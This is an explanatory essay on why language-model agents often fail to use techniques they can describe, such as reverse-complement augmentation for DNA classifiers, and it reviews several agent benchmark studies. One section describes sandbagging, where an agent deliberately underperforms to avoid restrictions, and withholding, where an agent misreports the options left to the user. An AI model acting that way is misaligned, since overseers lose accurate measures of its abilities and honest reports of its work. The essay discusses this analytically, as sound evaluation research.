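# How reliably language-model agents use expert knowledge they can state

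## What does it mean for an agent to know a technique and not use it?

A language model can often describe an expert technique correctly when asked, and then fail to use it when working by itself on a task that calls for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has to train a program to find promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. When asked about DNA, the model correctly explains that the molecule has two strands, that the second strand reads as the "reverse complement" of the first, and that adding reverse-complement copies of the training examples can help a program learn. When given only the promoter task, it spends its time adjusting a training setting called the learning rate and doesn't add those copies.

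Here, a model "knows" a technique if it can describe it correctly when asked directly, which implies nothing about understanding. What a model knows in this sense is its stated knowledge. Unprompted application is the correct use of a relevant technique when the task neither names it nor hints at it. The application gap is the share of relevant techniques that a model can state but does not use unprompted. Measuring this gap requires one test of whether the model can state the techniques and another of whether it uses them.

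### The DNA task and its vocabulary

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit examples. The DNA case involves two models. The language model writes code, and that code trains a classifier, which labels a piece of DNA as "promoter" or "no promoter".

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when it runs in a loop, reading the state of a task, acting with tools, reading the result and choosing what to do next. The harness is the software that runs this loop, passes on tool calls and manages the model's input. Each run leaves a trajectory, a full record of messages, tool calls, code and results, which is the place to look for signs that the agent used a technique.

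The agent is given training data, pieces of DNA labelled with the right answer, to train the classifier. It uses a second set, the validation data, to compare versions of the classifier. It cannot see the held-out test data, which are used to check whether the classifier works on new DNA or has only memorised its examples. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents in a similar way in *Automating ML for Science*. The working agent saw the training data and, where a task had them, the validation data, and a separate evaluation agent scored the finished result on the test set.

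Several techniques can raise that score. One is to tune the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training begins, by trying many values and keeping the best. The learning rate, for example, is a hyperparameter that controls how far each training step moves the classifier's numbers. Another is to change the model architecture, meaning what kinds of layers the classifier has, how many, and how they connect. A third is data augmentation, which can be used without changing either of these. It adds altered copies of the examples whose right answer stays the same, such as a mirrored photograph of a cat.

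For DNA, the natural altered copy is the reverse complement. You get it by swapping each letter for its partner (A with T, C with G) and reading the result backwards. GATTACA becomes CTAATGT after the swap and TGTAATC after the reversal. Doing this twice gives back the original. Ma (2025), in *Reverse-Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models*, counts promoter classification among the tasks where a sequence and its reverse complement have the same right answer. Yet models pretrained on DNA often give different answers for the two readings, so training on the copies might help. In the version of augmentation that Ma tested, the training program replaces each sequence with its reverse complement half the time and keeps the label.

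The agent in the illustration tunes hyperparameters instead, as real agents often do. Tuning was the most common kind of change in all three sets of agent runs that Zhong and colleagues categorized. On their genomics task, which is to predict the activity of chromatin (DNA as the cell packages it) from sequence, an agent restricted to hyperparameter search improved on the baseline by 2.7%. Without that restriction, the same agent improved on it by an average of 6.1% over four runs. Tuning alone therefore achieved less than half of the unrestricted agent's average gain, though the comparison does not show which techniques produced the rest. Zhong and colleagues also did not ask the agents beforehand what they knew, so their results cannot establish an application gap, which requires measuring both knowledge and use.

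### The steps from knowledge to use

An agent can fail to turn a fact into working code at any of six steps: encoding the fact, recalling it, recognising that it is relevant, choosing it over the alternatives, carrying it out correctly, and checking the result. These steps are a way of sorting failures, not a claim that a language model passes through six stages internally.

To use a technique, an agent must first have encoded it, meaning that training on text left the fact in the model in some retrievable form. Reverse-complement augmentation is fairly well known, so a large language model has very likely encountered it. *Caduceus* (Schiff et al., 2024) cites a 2019 discussion of its importance in genomics. A model that had not encountered it would also answer the direct question badly. Recall can fail next. In that case, the model answers well when asked, but never mentions reverse complements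 or the idea behind them in a trajectory with hundreds of messages about batch sizes and learning-rate schedules.

Recognition means seeing that a situation calls for a particular piece of knowledge, and it can fail even after recall succeeds. Suppose an agent begins its notes with a correct description of the double helix, including the two strands and how they pair, but then treats the DNA sequences in its training file as arbitrary letters. It has recalled the relevant fact without recognizing that the fact applies to the task.

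Suppose the agent does connect the technique to its task. It lists "reverse-complement copies" as the seventh item in its plan, starts with a learning-rate search, and keeps searching after a small improvement until time runs out. The failure is then in what the agent chose to work on, and that choice may be poor or defensible, depending on how much it had reason to expect reverse-complement copies to help.

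Failures of execution are harder to spot because the code usually runs. An agent that reverses the letters but forgets to swap each base for its complement turns GATTACA into ACATTAG, which is not the opposite strand's sequence, and trains the classifier on it under a promoter label. An agent that makes the copies before splitting the data can put a sequence in the training set and its reverse complement in the validation set, which inflates the validation score. Some DNA tasks require a row of values along the sequence instead of a single yes or no. For these tasks, as Ma explains, the row has to be reversed along with the letters, and copying it unchanged produces wrong labels.

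The last step is to check that the technique ran and that it helped. An agent may write correct augmentation code, leave it disabled for the whole run, and still list augmentation in its closing summary. Or it may enable augmentation but never compare the scores with and without the augmented copies, so it can't tell whether they helped or hurt.

Only a failure at encoding means the agent doesn't know the technique. A low test score looks much the same whichever step failed, so identifying that step takes evidence from the trajectory or from experiments that help the agent at only one step.

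### Inert knowledge and the general's army

Teachers knew this problem long before language models existed. In 1929, Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the central problem of all education was keeping knowledge from becoming inert. The term "inert knowledge" now refers to knowledge that a person can express but not use, such as foreign vocabulary that a student recalls easily in an exam but not in conversation. One explanation is that people store knowledge together with the situation in which they learned it, so they recall it only in very similar situations.

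In the classic experiments, reported in *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour, and surgery is impossible. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays will harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they combine there strongly enough to destroy it.

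Some students first read a story about a general who wants to take a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on every road, so he splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. In the second experiment, 143 students worked from booklets. Those with a story were told that it might contain hints, and they could reread it at any time. Of the students with the fortress story, 76% proposed the converging rays in full or in part, compared with 8% of those with no story. A third group read about a general who divides his troops the same way, but to stage a parade that will impress a dictator, and 49% of them proposed the converging rays.

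Every student who was given a story in that experiment was also given the hint. Gick and Holyoak later removed the hint. In their fourth experiment, students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, in what looked like a memory test, before they saw the tumour problem. They could recall the right story and apply it when given a hint, but solutions "decreased markedly" without one. Pedone et al. (2001) give rounded rates for this work and its 1983 sequel. About 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% solve it with the story and no hint, and roughly another 50% solve it once they get the hint. A textbook chapter, *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy*, puts the total after the hint at 75 to 92% and divides the process into noticing the analogy, mapping its parts and applying the result.

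The hint told people only that the story might help, not how armies correspond to rays. On Pedone's figures, about half of the participants had the knowledge they needed and lacked only a prompt to use it, which suggests that the difficulty lay in recall and recognition. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe comparing results with and without a hint as a common way to study retrieval. The same design can be applied to agents by running the task twice, once with the technique named and once without.

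Even with a hint, however, some students fail to apply what they have read. In the second experiment, around a quarter of the students with the fortress story failed, although they had the story on the desk and were told to consider it. In the third, students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 22 of 45 proposed dividing the troops. Students were told to try their own solution on the tumour problem, and nine of the 22 succeeded. Some of their military solutions included steps that an army could take but rays could not, such as gathering the groups near the fortress before the attack. So knowledge can come to mind in a form that does not suit the task.

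Later work is also more encouraging about people's ability to transfer knowledge unprompted. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices in statistics or programming often use worked examples as guides, and that unprompted transfer becomes much rarer when the two problems come from different fields and look unlike each other. Christensen and Schunn (2005) found that people stuck on insight problems picked up analogous cues they came across afterwards, without being told to. By that standard, the DNA agent has an easy case, because its fact and its task are both about DNA. If agents behaved like people, we would expect the gap to be small. The human experiments supply a precedent and a method, but they cannot explain why the gap should be large.

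### Three things that look the same from outside

An agent that writes a training script without reverse complements may not know the technique, and the obvious way to check is to ask it directly. If the model cannot explain the technique, its failure to use it is an ordinary limit of ability.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, differs from the application gap in that the agent aims for a worse result. For example, an agent might identify reversed copies as the best next move and be able to write the code, but leave them out to score lower, perhaps because a high score would bring restrictions on its use. In this case, encoding, recall and recognition have all worked. The application gap, as defined here, doesn't require such an aim, because an agent may be trying to get the best score it can and still miss the technique.

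A model can also withhold what it believes, which is a fault in what it reports. For example, an agent might rank adding reverse-complement copies first in its reasoning but tell the user that only tuning is left to try. An agent can also do excellent work and still withhold, if it adds the copies and doesn't mention them.

Sandbagging can be hard to distinguish from ignorance, because a model that hides an ability may also fail the direct question on purpose. The missing line of code is not evidence of motive, so an accusation of sandbagging needs other evidence, such as reasoning in the trajectory that mentions wanting to score low.

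### When leaving it out is right

An expert uses only a small part of what she knows on any given job, and an agent that applied every technique it could describe would work badly. In the DNA case, if the task changes from "is this a promoter?" to "which strand does this promoter come from?", reversing the sequence changes the right answer, so reversed copies that keep the old label would be mislabeled. Ma did not try augmentation on that task because it assumes a symmetry the task lacks. A related method that pushes the classifier towards the same answer for both readings lowered accuracy for all three DNA models in the test.

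Augmentation does not always help, even where the symmetry is a reasonable assumption. When Ma's models predicted gene activity from sequence, augmentation raised the share of variation explained from 0.378 to 0.444 for one model but lowered it from 0.403 to 0.389 for another. An agent that tried augmentation on the second model, saw the validation score drop and removed it would have done everything properly, but its final script would contain no trace of the technique.

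Another way to use the same fact is to train on the original sequences only, run the finished classifier on both readings and average the two answers, which doubles the computing for each prediction. On Ma's promoter tasks, this averaging beat augmentation for two of the three models, by a measure of agreement between predictions and true labels. Ma did not report a promoter score for models with no treatment, so those results don't show how much augmentation improves on doing nothing. One can also build the symmetry into the architecture. *Caduceus* reviews both approaches and cites earlier work in which combining the predictions afterwards often did better than the built-in version.

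The definition of the gap includes only relevant techniques. Before counting a missing technique against an agent, someone therefore has to show that it suited the task and the model, that the agent had not already gained the same benefit another way, and that the time it would have taken was not better used elsewhere. For reverse complements and promoters, it is fair to presume the first condition, but the other two depend on the run.

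## How can the gap between stating and using be measured?

In the experiments with the general's army, comparing students with and without the hint was informative because the experimenters had made the students memorise the story. Nobody can be as sure what a language model has learned in training. An agent that doesn't use a technique even after a hint may never have learned it, or may be able to describe it but not program it. So the comparison needs four conditions instead of two, all with the same model and tasks.

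The first of the four conditions is a direct question that tests whether the model can explain the technique. In the other three, the model works as an agent with either no hint, a naming prompt that names the technique without explaining it, or a recipe prompt that also gives the steps. The table shows how these conditions would apply to the DNA task, alongside invented results for a test of 100 technique-task pairs. Each pair matches a technique with a task that calls for it, such as reverse-complement copies with promoter classification.

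| Condition | What the model gets in the DNA case | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | "How can one enlarge a set of labelled DNA sequences without new experiments?" | Explains 90 of 100 |
| No hint | The data, the goal and the time limit | Uses 18 of those 90 |
| Naming prompt | The same, plus "Use reverse-complement augmentation" | Uses 72 of those 90 |
| Recipe prompt | The same, plus the steps: split the data, swap the letters in the training sequences, reverse them, keep the label | Uses 81 of those 90 |

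The three agent conditions use the same harness, tools and time limit. Each starts in a fresh session, because a direct question in the same conversation would be a hint.

Let K be the number of pairs for which the model explains the technique correctly. Let U₀ be the number of those K pairs in which it uses the technique correctly with no hint, and U₁ the number with a naming prompt. Then:

application gap = 1 − U₀ / K

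reminder gain = 100 × (U₁ − U₀) / K, in percentage points

In the invented test, the application gap is 1 − 18/90, or 80%. A reminder fixes 54 of the 72 failures that occur without a hint, so the reminder gain is 100 × (72 − 18)/90, or 60 points. The recipe fixes 9 more, which adds another 10 points, and 9 failures remain.

Dividing by K separates failure to use knowledge from lack of knowledge. Suppose the model had explained only 30 of the 100 techniques and used the same 18. The number of unused techniques would still be 82, but the application gap would be 40% instead of 80%, and the model would not have known most of the techniques it left unused.

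### What the cured and uncured failures suggest

Naming the technique fixed 54 failures, which most resemble those of the students who needed a hint. The agent could write the code, so it probably failed to recall the technique, recognize that it applied, or choose it. The naming prompt cannot separate these, because "Use reverse-complement augmentation" brings the technique to mind, marks it as relevant and settles the choice. It works equally well on an agent that never thought of the technique and on one that listed it seventh in its plan. The trajectory of the run without a hint may show which of these happened. A softer prompt, such as "Consider whether reverse-complement augmentation suits this task", would also help, since it leaves the choice to the agent.

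The nine failures that took a recipe to fix suggest trouble with execution, but a recipe can also tell the model something it didn't know. For example, a model might describe augmentation well in general terms without knowing that the copies must be made after the data is split. The recipe would then have supplied the missing fact, and the direct question would have been too easy to reveal that the model lacked it.

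The remaining nine are hard to interpret. The model may be unable to follow even explicit steps, the run may have hit its time limit, a tool may have failed, or the agent may have tried the technique and rightly dropped it.

This arithmetic assumes that help never hurts, but real results don't always fit that assumption. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested conditions close to the three agent conditions in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a task might be to put a heated mug on a table. Six models chose each action from a list, and they tended to put the mug down cold. To check whether the models knew which step was missing, the researchers took 116 moments when the next action could be this kind of mistake and removed the instruction to place the object from the goal. One model, JEV, then put 77.6% of its probability on the missing step, compared with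 14.6% under the full goal.

Adding the general reminder "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" had little effect, changing success rates by between −2.8 and +5.2 points. When a worked example about a mug was also added, the success rate of one version of the model Qwen rose from 41.7% to 58.3%, but that of another model, Decider v1.2, fell from 89.7% to 85.3%. The reminder is weaker than a naming prompt because it says only that there may be a dependency and leaves the model to find it. Still, the fall suggests that a prompt can also make runs fail, which the formulas can hide. A net gain of 54 could mean that the prompt fixed 54 runs, or that it fixed 60 and made 6 fail, so the results should include both counts. Repeated runs also matter because some outcomes change by chance.

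### Holding the knowledge fixed

None of the studies described here ran all four conditions on the same tasks, but several used parts of the design. The "potemkin rate" in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) is similar to counting failures only where the explanation was right. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined 94.2% correctly. Where the definition was right, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of the concept and 40% of the time at editing one.

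When asked yes/no questions about whether an example fitted the concept, the models got about 28% wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this error rate to correct for guessing, giving a failure rate of 55%. Guessing gets half of such questions right, so the correction makes pure guessing count as 100% failure. Newer models have long since overtaken those tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the numbers matter less now than the method. Every task named the concept, so the models never had to notice that a situation called for it. These failures therefore belong with those that persist even when the prompt names the concept.

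In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) varied how hard the knowledge is to apply. They started with multiple-choice questions from Korean benchmarks. Most were questions that at least two of three Korean models had answered wrongly. For each question, a language model listed the facts behind the right and wrong answers, then wrote new questions that needed only those facts. Automated checks and human annotators cut 1,964 candidates to 287 questions.

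One of the original questions is about recovering traces of an accelerant, such as petrol, from the remains of a fire. The reader has to identify the method in which charcoal hangs in the space above the debris in a container. The answer is adsorption, because the charcoal captures the vapour on its surface. A harder version replaces the word "charcoal" with "small black carbonaceous granules", so the reader has to infer that the granules capture the vapour. The hardest version adds a hot water bath, droplets under the lid and a vial of solvent. Each of these details suggests one of the other answer choices, and the reader has to decide which rule applies.

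Kim and colleagues had versions of 30 of the original questions at all three levels of demand for application. As that demand rose, misapplied knowledge accounted for 37.3%, then 60.0%, then 76.9% of the three Korean models' errors, while the share from missing or wrong knowledge fell from 41.8% to 14.3%. These figures don't measure how often the models made errors. Another language model classified the errors by reading the models' reasoning.

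A more direct test was to put the knowledge in the prompt. Given three relevant facts, seven of the eight models in the full comparison got at least 83.3% of the middle-level questions right. On the hardest level, the same seven scored between 62.7% and 94.3%. Adding statements about how the facts apply raised scores on the hardest level for all eight models, by 2.9 to 15.3 points. On the fire question, for example, the model A.X K1 first chose the wrong method, switched to a different wrong method when it had the facts, and got it right only after reading that the method depends on how the vapour is captured, not where. On the hardest level, the application statements corrected 47 of A.X K1's wrong answers but also made 15 of its right answers wrong.

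Models therefore sometimes fail to apply facts even when given them, but it is less clear how large this problem is for the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both the middle and the hardest versions in the matched set, and the drop between those levels was statistically significant for only one of the eight models. Multiple choice is also very different from unprompted use, because the word "adsorption" is among the options and the model never has to think of it.

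The opposite approach is to test the model on tasks that require knowledge it cannot have. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, built 15 office and data tasks that depend on private rules, most of them arbitrary. In one, the agent calculates the cost of a product from its parts. The correct answer adds a 12% overhead that compounds at each level of assembly and counts any part without a price as 0.00. A sensible agent could choose differently and get the wrong answer. The instructions mention an in-house specification and tell the agent to follow common conventions if it cannot find it.

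Claude Opus 4.8 ran each task five times with a short file of the rules and five times without it, under identical instructions. It passed 68.0% of the runs with the file and none without. On the costing task, Tian and colleagues also tried a file that looked the same but had three wrong values, and the agent went from five passes out of five to none. This control is worth copying because it shows that the file's content mattered, not just its presence.

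The tasks were built to produce the 0%, so the 24 of 75 runs that failed with the rules available may be more interesting. Fifteen of them came from three tasks that the agent never passed. Ignorance of the private rules doesn't explain these failures well, but they don't show that the agent couldn't apply the rules either, because, as Tian and colleagues point out, trouble with tools or with finding files would look the same. Their design also doesn't measure how agents use knowledge from training, because it deliberately excludes that knowledge from the test.

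### Splitting failure into stages

If each kind of help repairs one stage of the work, adding them one after another should show where an agent gets stuck. Zhou, Tang and colleagues tried this in the building game Minecraft in *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026). Agents had to wire up lamps so that pressing a button lit them together or in a set rhythm. In the game's wiring, a signal dies out after 15 blocks. A part called a repeater restores it, but only in one direction and with a delay. Simple wiring may be enough for four lamps, but 64 need repeaters in the right places.

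Each of eight models attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, succeeded in 26.0% of its attempts, and in 52.5% when given short hints about what to investigate. The hints raised every model's success rate by 15.0 to 27.0 percentage points. The researchers then added a second agent that ran controlled experiments in the game and wrote up its findings for the first, and Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rose to 64.0%.

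Zhou and colleagues call the remaining 36.0 points the "application gap", but their term covers everything their help did not fix, including spatial reasoning and writing code. They did not test what the models could state, so this is not the application gap defined here, and the 26.5 points from the hints are not quite a reminder gain. The hints were keywords for things the agent still had to find out, because it is hard for a model to know the exact wiring rules in advance.

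Some of those keywords also revealed more than others. "Signal-Strength-Decay" names a topic, while "Repeater-Signal-Regeneration", the hint for one of the 64-lamp tasks, nearly names the solution. Zhou and colleagues add that a hint may work partly by signalling that exploration is needed at all. The hints also always came first, so the 11.5 points for the experimenting agent are only what it added to them, and the reverse order might have divided the total of 38 points differently. The study makes a good case that deciding what to look into is a large obstacle in itself, but it can't show how much of what the agents lacked was already in the model.

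### Four ways to get the wrong number

A direct question can give away its own answer. "Would reverse-complement copies help to train a promoter classifier?" names the technique and the task, and strongly suggests that the answer is yes. Guessing can also inflate the score. If a model knows 80 techniques out of 100 and guesses on yes/no questions about the other 20, it will appear to know about 90. When it then fails to use the ten it guessed correctly, those failures will be mistaken for a gap between knowing and applying. Open questions with written answers are safer, though questions that are too vague will miss things the model does know. Leaks are also hard to prevent through instructions alone. Kim and colleagues instructed their question-writing model not to state or paraphrase the knowledge it was testing, and 27.5% of the first drafts still failed the check for this.

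Hints can also leak by supplying facts the model never had. In *Memphis*, a simulated task by Ahmed and Khalil (2026), an agent manages two workers in Cairo who buy parts and assemble desk lamps. GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without a hint and 9.2 with a one-page hint. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.6. These gains can't be attributed to reminding alone, because the page gives facts about the simulated city that the models had no way to know beforehand, such as where to buy the parts and who can wire them. Ahmed and Khalil attribute much of Sol's difficulty to not knowing such facts. They also wrote the page around Sol's mistakes, which may be why it helped Sol so much more than Opus.

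The four-condition design can test for this by running the naming prompt on the ten pairs that the model could not explain. If the bare name helps there too, either the name itself gives the model information or the direct question missed knowledge that the model had. Naming an irrelevant technique on some runs, similar to Tian and colleagues' wrong file, would show how much of the gain comes from adding any instruction.

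A third error is to count techniques that would not have helped. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) includes a task in which the agent has access to a specialist model that is weaker than the general language model running the agent. The agent should not use the specialist, but a simple count of use would score that as a failure. The study's main measure avoids this error because it applies only to tasks where the specialist is better. It measures how much of the distance between the general model's score and the specialist's score the agent closes.

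Suppose that in the invented test, 20 of the 72 unused techniques would not have improved the score, and the naming prompt made the agent use all 20 anyway. Without those pairs, K falls to 70 and the application gap to 74%. The reminder gain drops further, from 60 points to 49, because it had counted 20 uses that improved nothing. The best evidence that a technique helps on a task is a working implementation by an expert. The agent's own recipe run is a poor substitute, since a botched attempt can make a good technique look useless.

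The last mistake, comparing scores from different tests, is probably the most tempting because the scores are so easy to find. If a model scores 90% on a multiple-choice biology exam and 26% on an agent benchmark, the 64-point difference does not measure the gap between stating and using knowledge. The two tests cover different knowledge and are scored differently, and only the exam rewards guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that a short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, which good questions can rule out. If a language model misunderstands the concept in other ways, it can pass the exam without being able to use the concept.

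Comparing what a model can state with what it uses can mislead even when both tests cover exactly the same facts. Tian and colleagues took two of their tasks and put the private rules and the data into a chat with the model Qwen3.6-Plus. In all 20 conversations it restated the rules correctly and then solved the task. As an agent, with the rules available in files, it passed none of its ten runs on the same two tasks. Subtracting one score from the other would give an application gap of 100%, even though the model could both state and apply the rules. The chat needed no tools or search for files, and one of the two tasks was a cut-down version, so Tian and colleagues suspect that the agent failed because of how it handled tools, files and output formats. Such problems would also inflate the application gap in the four-condition design. They should distort the reminder gain less, because an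 agent that can't find its files will usually fail even when the prompt names the technique.

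## Which techniques do machine-learning agents use when nobody suggests any?

The condition without a hint is the easiest of the four to run, because it needs only an agent, a task and a time limit. The trajectories then show what the agent tried. Zhong and colleagues ran it on a large scale with AGENT4SCI, the collection that includes the genomics task described earlier. AGENT4SCI has 25 tasks from 20 published benchmarks, which are standard problems with shared data and a fixed way of scoring. The tasks come from 11 scientific fields and include forecasting the carbon in forests, finding dead trees in aerial photographs and cleaning up the signal from a dark-matter experiment. On every task, the agent starts from the best published model, which the researchers had rebuilt and checked, and tries to improve its score.

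The four agents were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each run had eight powerful GPUs (H200s) and 12 hours without human help. Zhong and colleagues told each agent that it was an AI scientist and asked it to keep designing, running and analysing experiments until the time ran out. They named no technique, but the agent began by reading the benchmark's paper and code, so a paper that mentions a useful technique could act as a hint.

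Opus improved on the published models by an average of 10.4%, Sonnet by 9.6%, Gemini by 6.8% and Codex by 4.4%. At least one agent beat the starting model on every benchmark, but the best gain was 1.1% on one and 64.4% on another. Such a wide range can make the averages misleading. Two benchmarks supplied more than half of Opus's total gain, and its average over the other 18 was about 5.4%. Sonnet came first on nine benchmarks and Opus on six. Gemini's average is probably too high, because on seven benchmarks it saved no usable model in its first run and the researchers reran it until it did. Most of the results come from a single run per agent, and Zhong and colleagues warn against using them to rank the agents.

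### Augmentation and architecture changes are common

To see where the gains came from, Zhong and colleagues sorted the methods that the agents used, excluding Sonnet. Opus relied mainly on hyperparameter tuning (56%) and architecture changes (44%). Codex's figures were 44% for tuning and 24% each for data augmentation, feature engineering (computing new inputs from the raw data) and changes to the loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce). Gemini's were 48% for tuning and 32% for architecture changes.

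These percentages appear to be shares of the 25 tasks, since all of them are multiples of 4%. Codex's add up to 116%, so one task can count under several methods. If they are shares of tasks, Opus changed the architecture on 11 tasks and Codex used augmentation on six.

When nobody suggested a technique, these agents mostly used ones that work on almost any dataset, including augmentation, architecture changes, larger models, longer training and smoother learning-rate schedules. Zhong and colleagues found that all three agents rarely made changes specific to the scientific problem, which depend on knowing what the data describe.

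Reverse-complement augmentation shows why the two claims are easy to confuse. It counts as data augmentation, as mirroring a photograph does, but it requires knowing that DNA has two strands. A count of how often agents augment their data doesn't separate techniques that need scientific knowledge from those that don't. Similarly, adding four layers and building in the symmetry of the double helix both count as architecture changes. In some of the six tasks where Codex used augmentation, it may well have drawn on scientific knowledge.

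AGENT4SCI also has no results from human researchers on the same tasks, so there is no human baseline for judging what counts as "rare". Zhong and colleagues say they could not recruit the right experts for long enough. Perhaps a specialist with 12 hours and a strong published model would also spend most of the time on tuning.

An older study, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025), gives a very different picture of how inventive agents are by default. Zou and colleagues gave agents eight problems from machine-learning research, such as learning new tasks without forgetting old ones and keeping a model from revealing its training data. The agents started from existing research code and had up to 100 steps in each of three rounds. The researchers then calculated what share of each agent's changes was algorithmic (new losses, architectures or training schemes) rather than engineering,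 such as tuning or fixing infrastructure.

With GPT-5, that share was 0.83 in the AI Scientist harness, which pursues many ideas in parallel, and 0.84 in AIDE, which branches from earlier versions of the code. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.78 and 0.65 in the same two harnesses. With Claude Code running Opus 4.1, it was 0.25.

The high figures are consistent with AGENT4SCI. Zou and colleagues expected the agents to propose new or improved methods, and the problems were about machine learning, so a good algorithmic idea required no biology or physics. The figures suggest that the techniques agents usually use depend on the harness and the brief as well as the model. The figure for Claude Code is too weak to show which of these matters most, because Claude Code was the only agent to run an Anthropic model and completed only 7% of its steps on average before stopping.

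A count of changes can also overstate what an agent used. AIDE sometimes wrote new components but never connected them to the program that ran, so the edits had no effect. On two of the eight problems, it failed to improve on the starting code.

### A physics problem and a better detector

Most of Opus's gain in AGENT4SCI came from two benchmarks. One of them, Mars-Bench, includes a task in which a model has to find cone-shaped landforms in images of Mars. The published solution used a detector called RetinaNet. Opus replaced it with Faster R-CNN, and the detection score rose from 16.5 to 30.4. Faster R-CNN is from 2015, two years before RetinaNet, and is a standard tool for finding objects in pictures. It is a general technique rather than a scientific one, since choosing it took judgment about detectors but no knowledge of planetary science.

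In the other benchmark, PFDelta, a model predicts the state of an electricity grid from the supply and demand at each point. The score, called the power balance loss, measures how far the prediction violates the physical rule that the power flowing into any point must equal the power flowing out. The published model learned largely by imitating solved examples. Opus added a squared version of the power balance loss to the quantity the model was trained to reduce, gave more weight to an existing error term and changed the learning-rate schedule. The power balance loss fell from 0.39 to 0.14, a 64.4% improvement.

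Whether this change counts as scientific knowledge is debatable, and two people counting scientific techniques could easily classify the run differently. Zhong and colleagues credit the change to a "domain insight" when they compare it with tuning. But they also contrast it with a later, better solution, which Opus found with the help of skill files and which they describe as closer to physics than to engineering. An engineer who knew nothing about electricity might also think of training a model on the measure used to grade it.

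Zhong and colleagues repeated both benchmarks three more times with Opus. On Mars-Bench, the gain was between 44.3% and 47.6% every time. On PFDelta, Opus reached the insight about the training objective in only two of the four runs. Its gains were 64.4% and 65.3% in two runs, and 32.5% and 29.4% in the other two. The other agents' results on PFDelta also varied widely, with 39.0% for Sonnet, 12.8% for Gemini and 4.6% for Codex.

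This is the closest AGENT4SCI comes to showing that an agent has an ability it doesn't reliably use. All four runs used the same model, task and instruction, without hints, and some reached the insight, so Opus was capable of reaching it in the runs that missed it. The results don't show that Opus knew the technique in advance, since it may have worked it out during the successful runs. But measuring unprompted use from a single run would have shown either complete success or complete failure, depending on luck. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from insight vary more than gains from engineering. That seems plausible, though PFDelta is the only example of insight among the repeated benchmarks.

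The tuning-only test, in which Opus could not change the loss, the architecture or anything else structural, recovered a little under half of the gain on the genomics task. The test also covered five other benchmarks, and the table shows the results.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Average gain, unrestricted | Gain from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Classify astronomical objects that change over time | 0.5% | 0.2% |
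| TIDMAD | Remove noise from dark-matter data | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub | Predict properties of chemical mixtures | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench | Find and outline features in images of Mars | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta | Predict the state of an electricity grid | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning accounts for only a small part of the agents' largest gains. One reason may be that earlier researchers had already done it. Of the 20 published models the agents started from, ten came with settings their creators had tuned, seven of them through a systematic search.

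### How the search narrows

Zhong and colleagues found a pattern, which they call exploration collapse, that may explain why agents do so much tuning for so little gain. Early in a run, the agent tries varied ideas, but once one of them works, it spends more and more of its time on small adjustments and on ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. For example, an agent might find within the first hour that a particular activation function (a small formula applied inside each layer) improves the score. It then often spends the rest of the run adjusting learning rates and random seeds around that choice instead of trying something substantially different.

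On the forest-carbon benchmark, for example, Opus reduced the forecasting error by 14.7% with a final ensemble of 14 models, all of the published type. Training them took about 49 GPU-hours.

More time doesn't necessarily help. In a separate three-day run on a harder version of the electricity problem, Opus tried several architectures and loss functions in the first 12 hours, then spent the remaining 60 tuning learning rates. It did this even though it had skill files meant to prevent such narrowing.

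Because of exploration collapse, some of the failures behind the application gap are failures of choice rather than recall. In these cases, the agent thought of an idea in the first hour but never returned to it. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many of the abandoned ideas were scientific or how many would have worked, so it is hard to say how much of the rarity of scientific ideas exploration collapse explains.

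It also can't explain Codex's runs very well, because Codex hardly searched in the same sense. It usually settled on one long script within the first hour, then waited for it to finish. The script could run more than a hundred experiments, but Codex didn't look at the results along the way. Codex was active for about one of the 12 hours, while Opus checked logs and planned new experiments for nearly the whole period. If Codex didn't think of a technique in that first hour, it had almost no chance of using it later, whatever the early results were.

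Zou and colleagues found some evidence that agents perform worse when they search narrowly. Agents that made more varied code changes tended to perform better on six of the eight problems and worse on the other two. The correlation was as high as 0.96 on the problem of learning without forgetting. Variety may not be the cause, because The AI Scientist, which made the most varied changes, also used a different model from Claude Code and completed a different number of steps.

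The second pattern is that agents routinely present well-established techniques as creative in their reasoning, which Zhong and colleagues call novelty miscalibration. For example, Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough, though this way of lowering the learning rate along a smooth curve has long been standard practice.

A language model would very likely say that cosine schedules are standard if asked directly. If so, there would be a small gap between what the model can state about a technique and how it treats that technique during a task. AGENT4SCI did not test this. The gap could still matter in practice, because an agent that already regards its schedule as a bold idea has less reason to look for a bold idea in the science.

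### What the agents could have described

Like Zhong and colleagues, Zou and colleagues counted the techniques agents used but didn't ask which ones the agents could describe. Neither study therefore shows whether the models didn't know the techniques they left out, didn't think of them, or had good reason to expect little from them.

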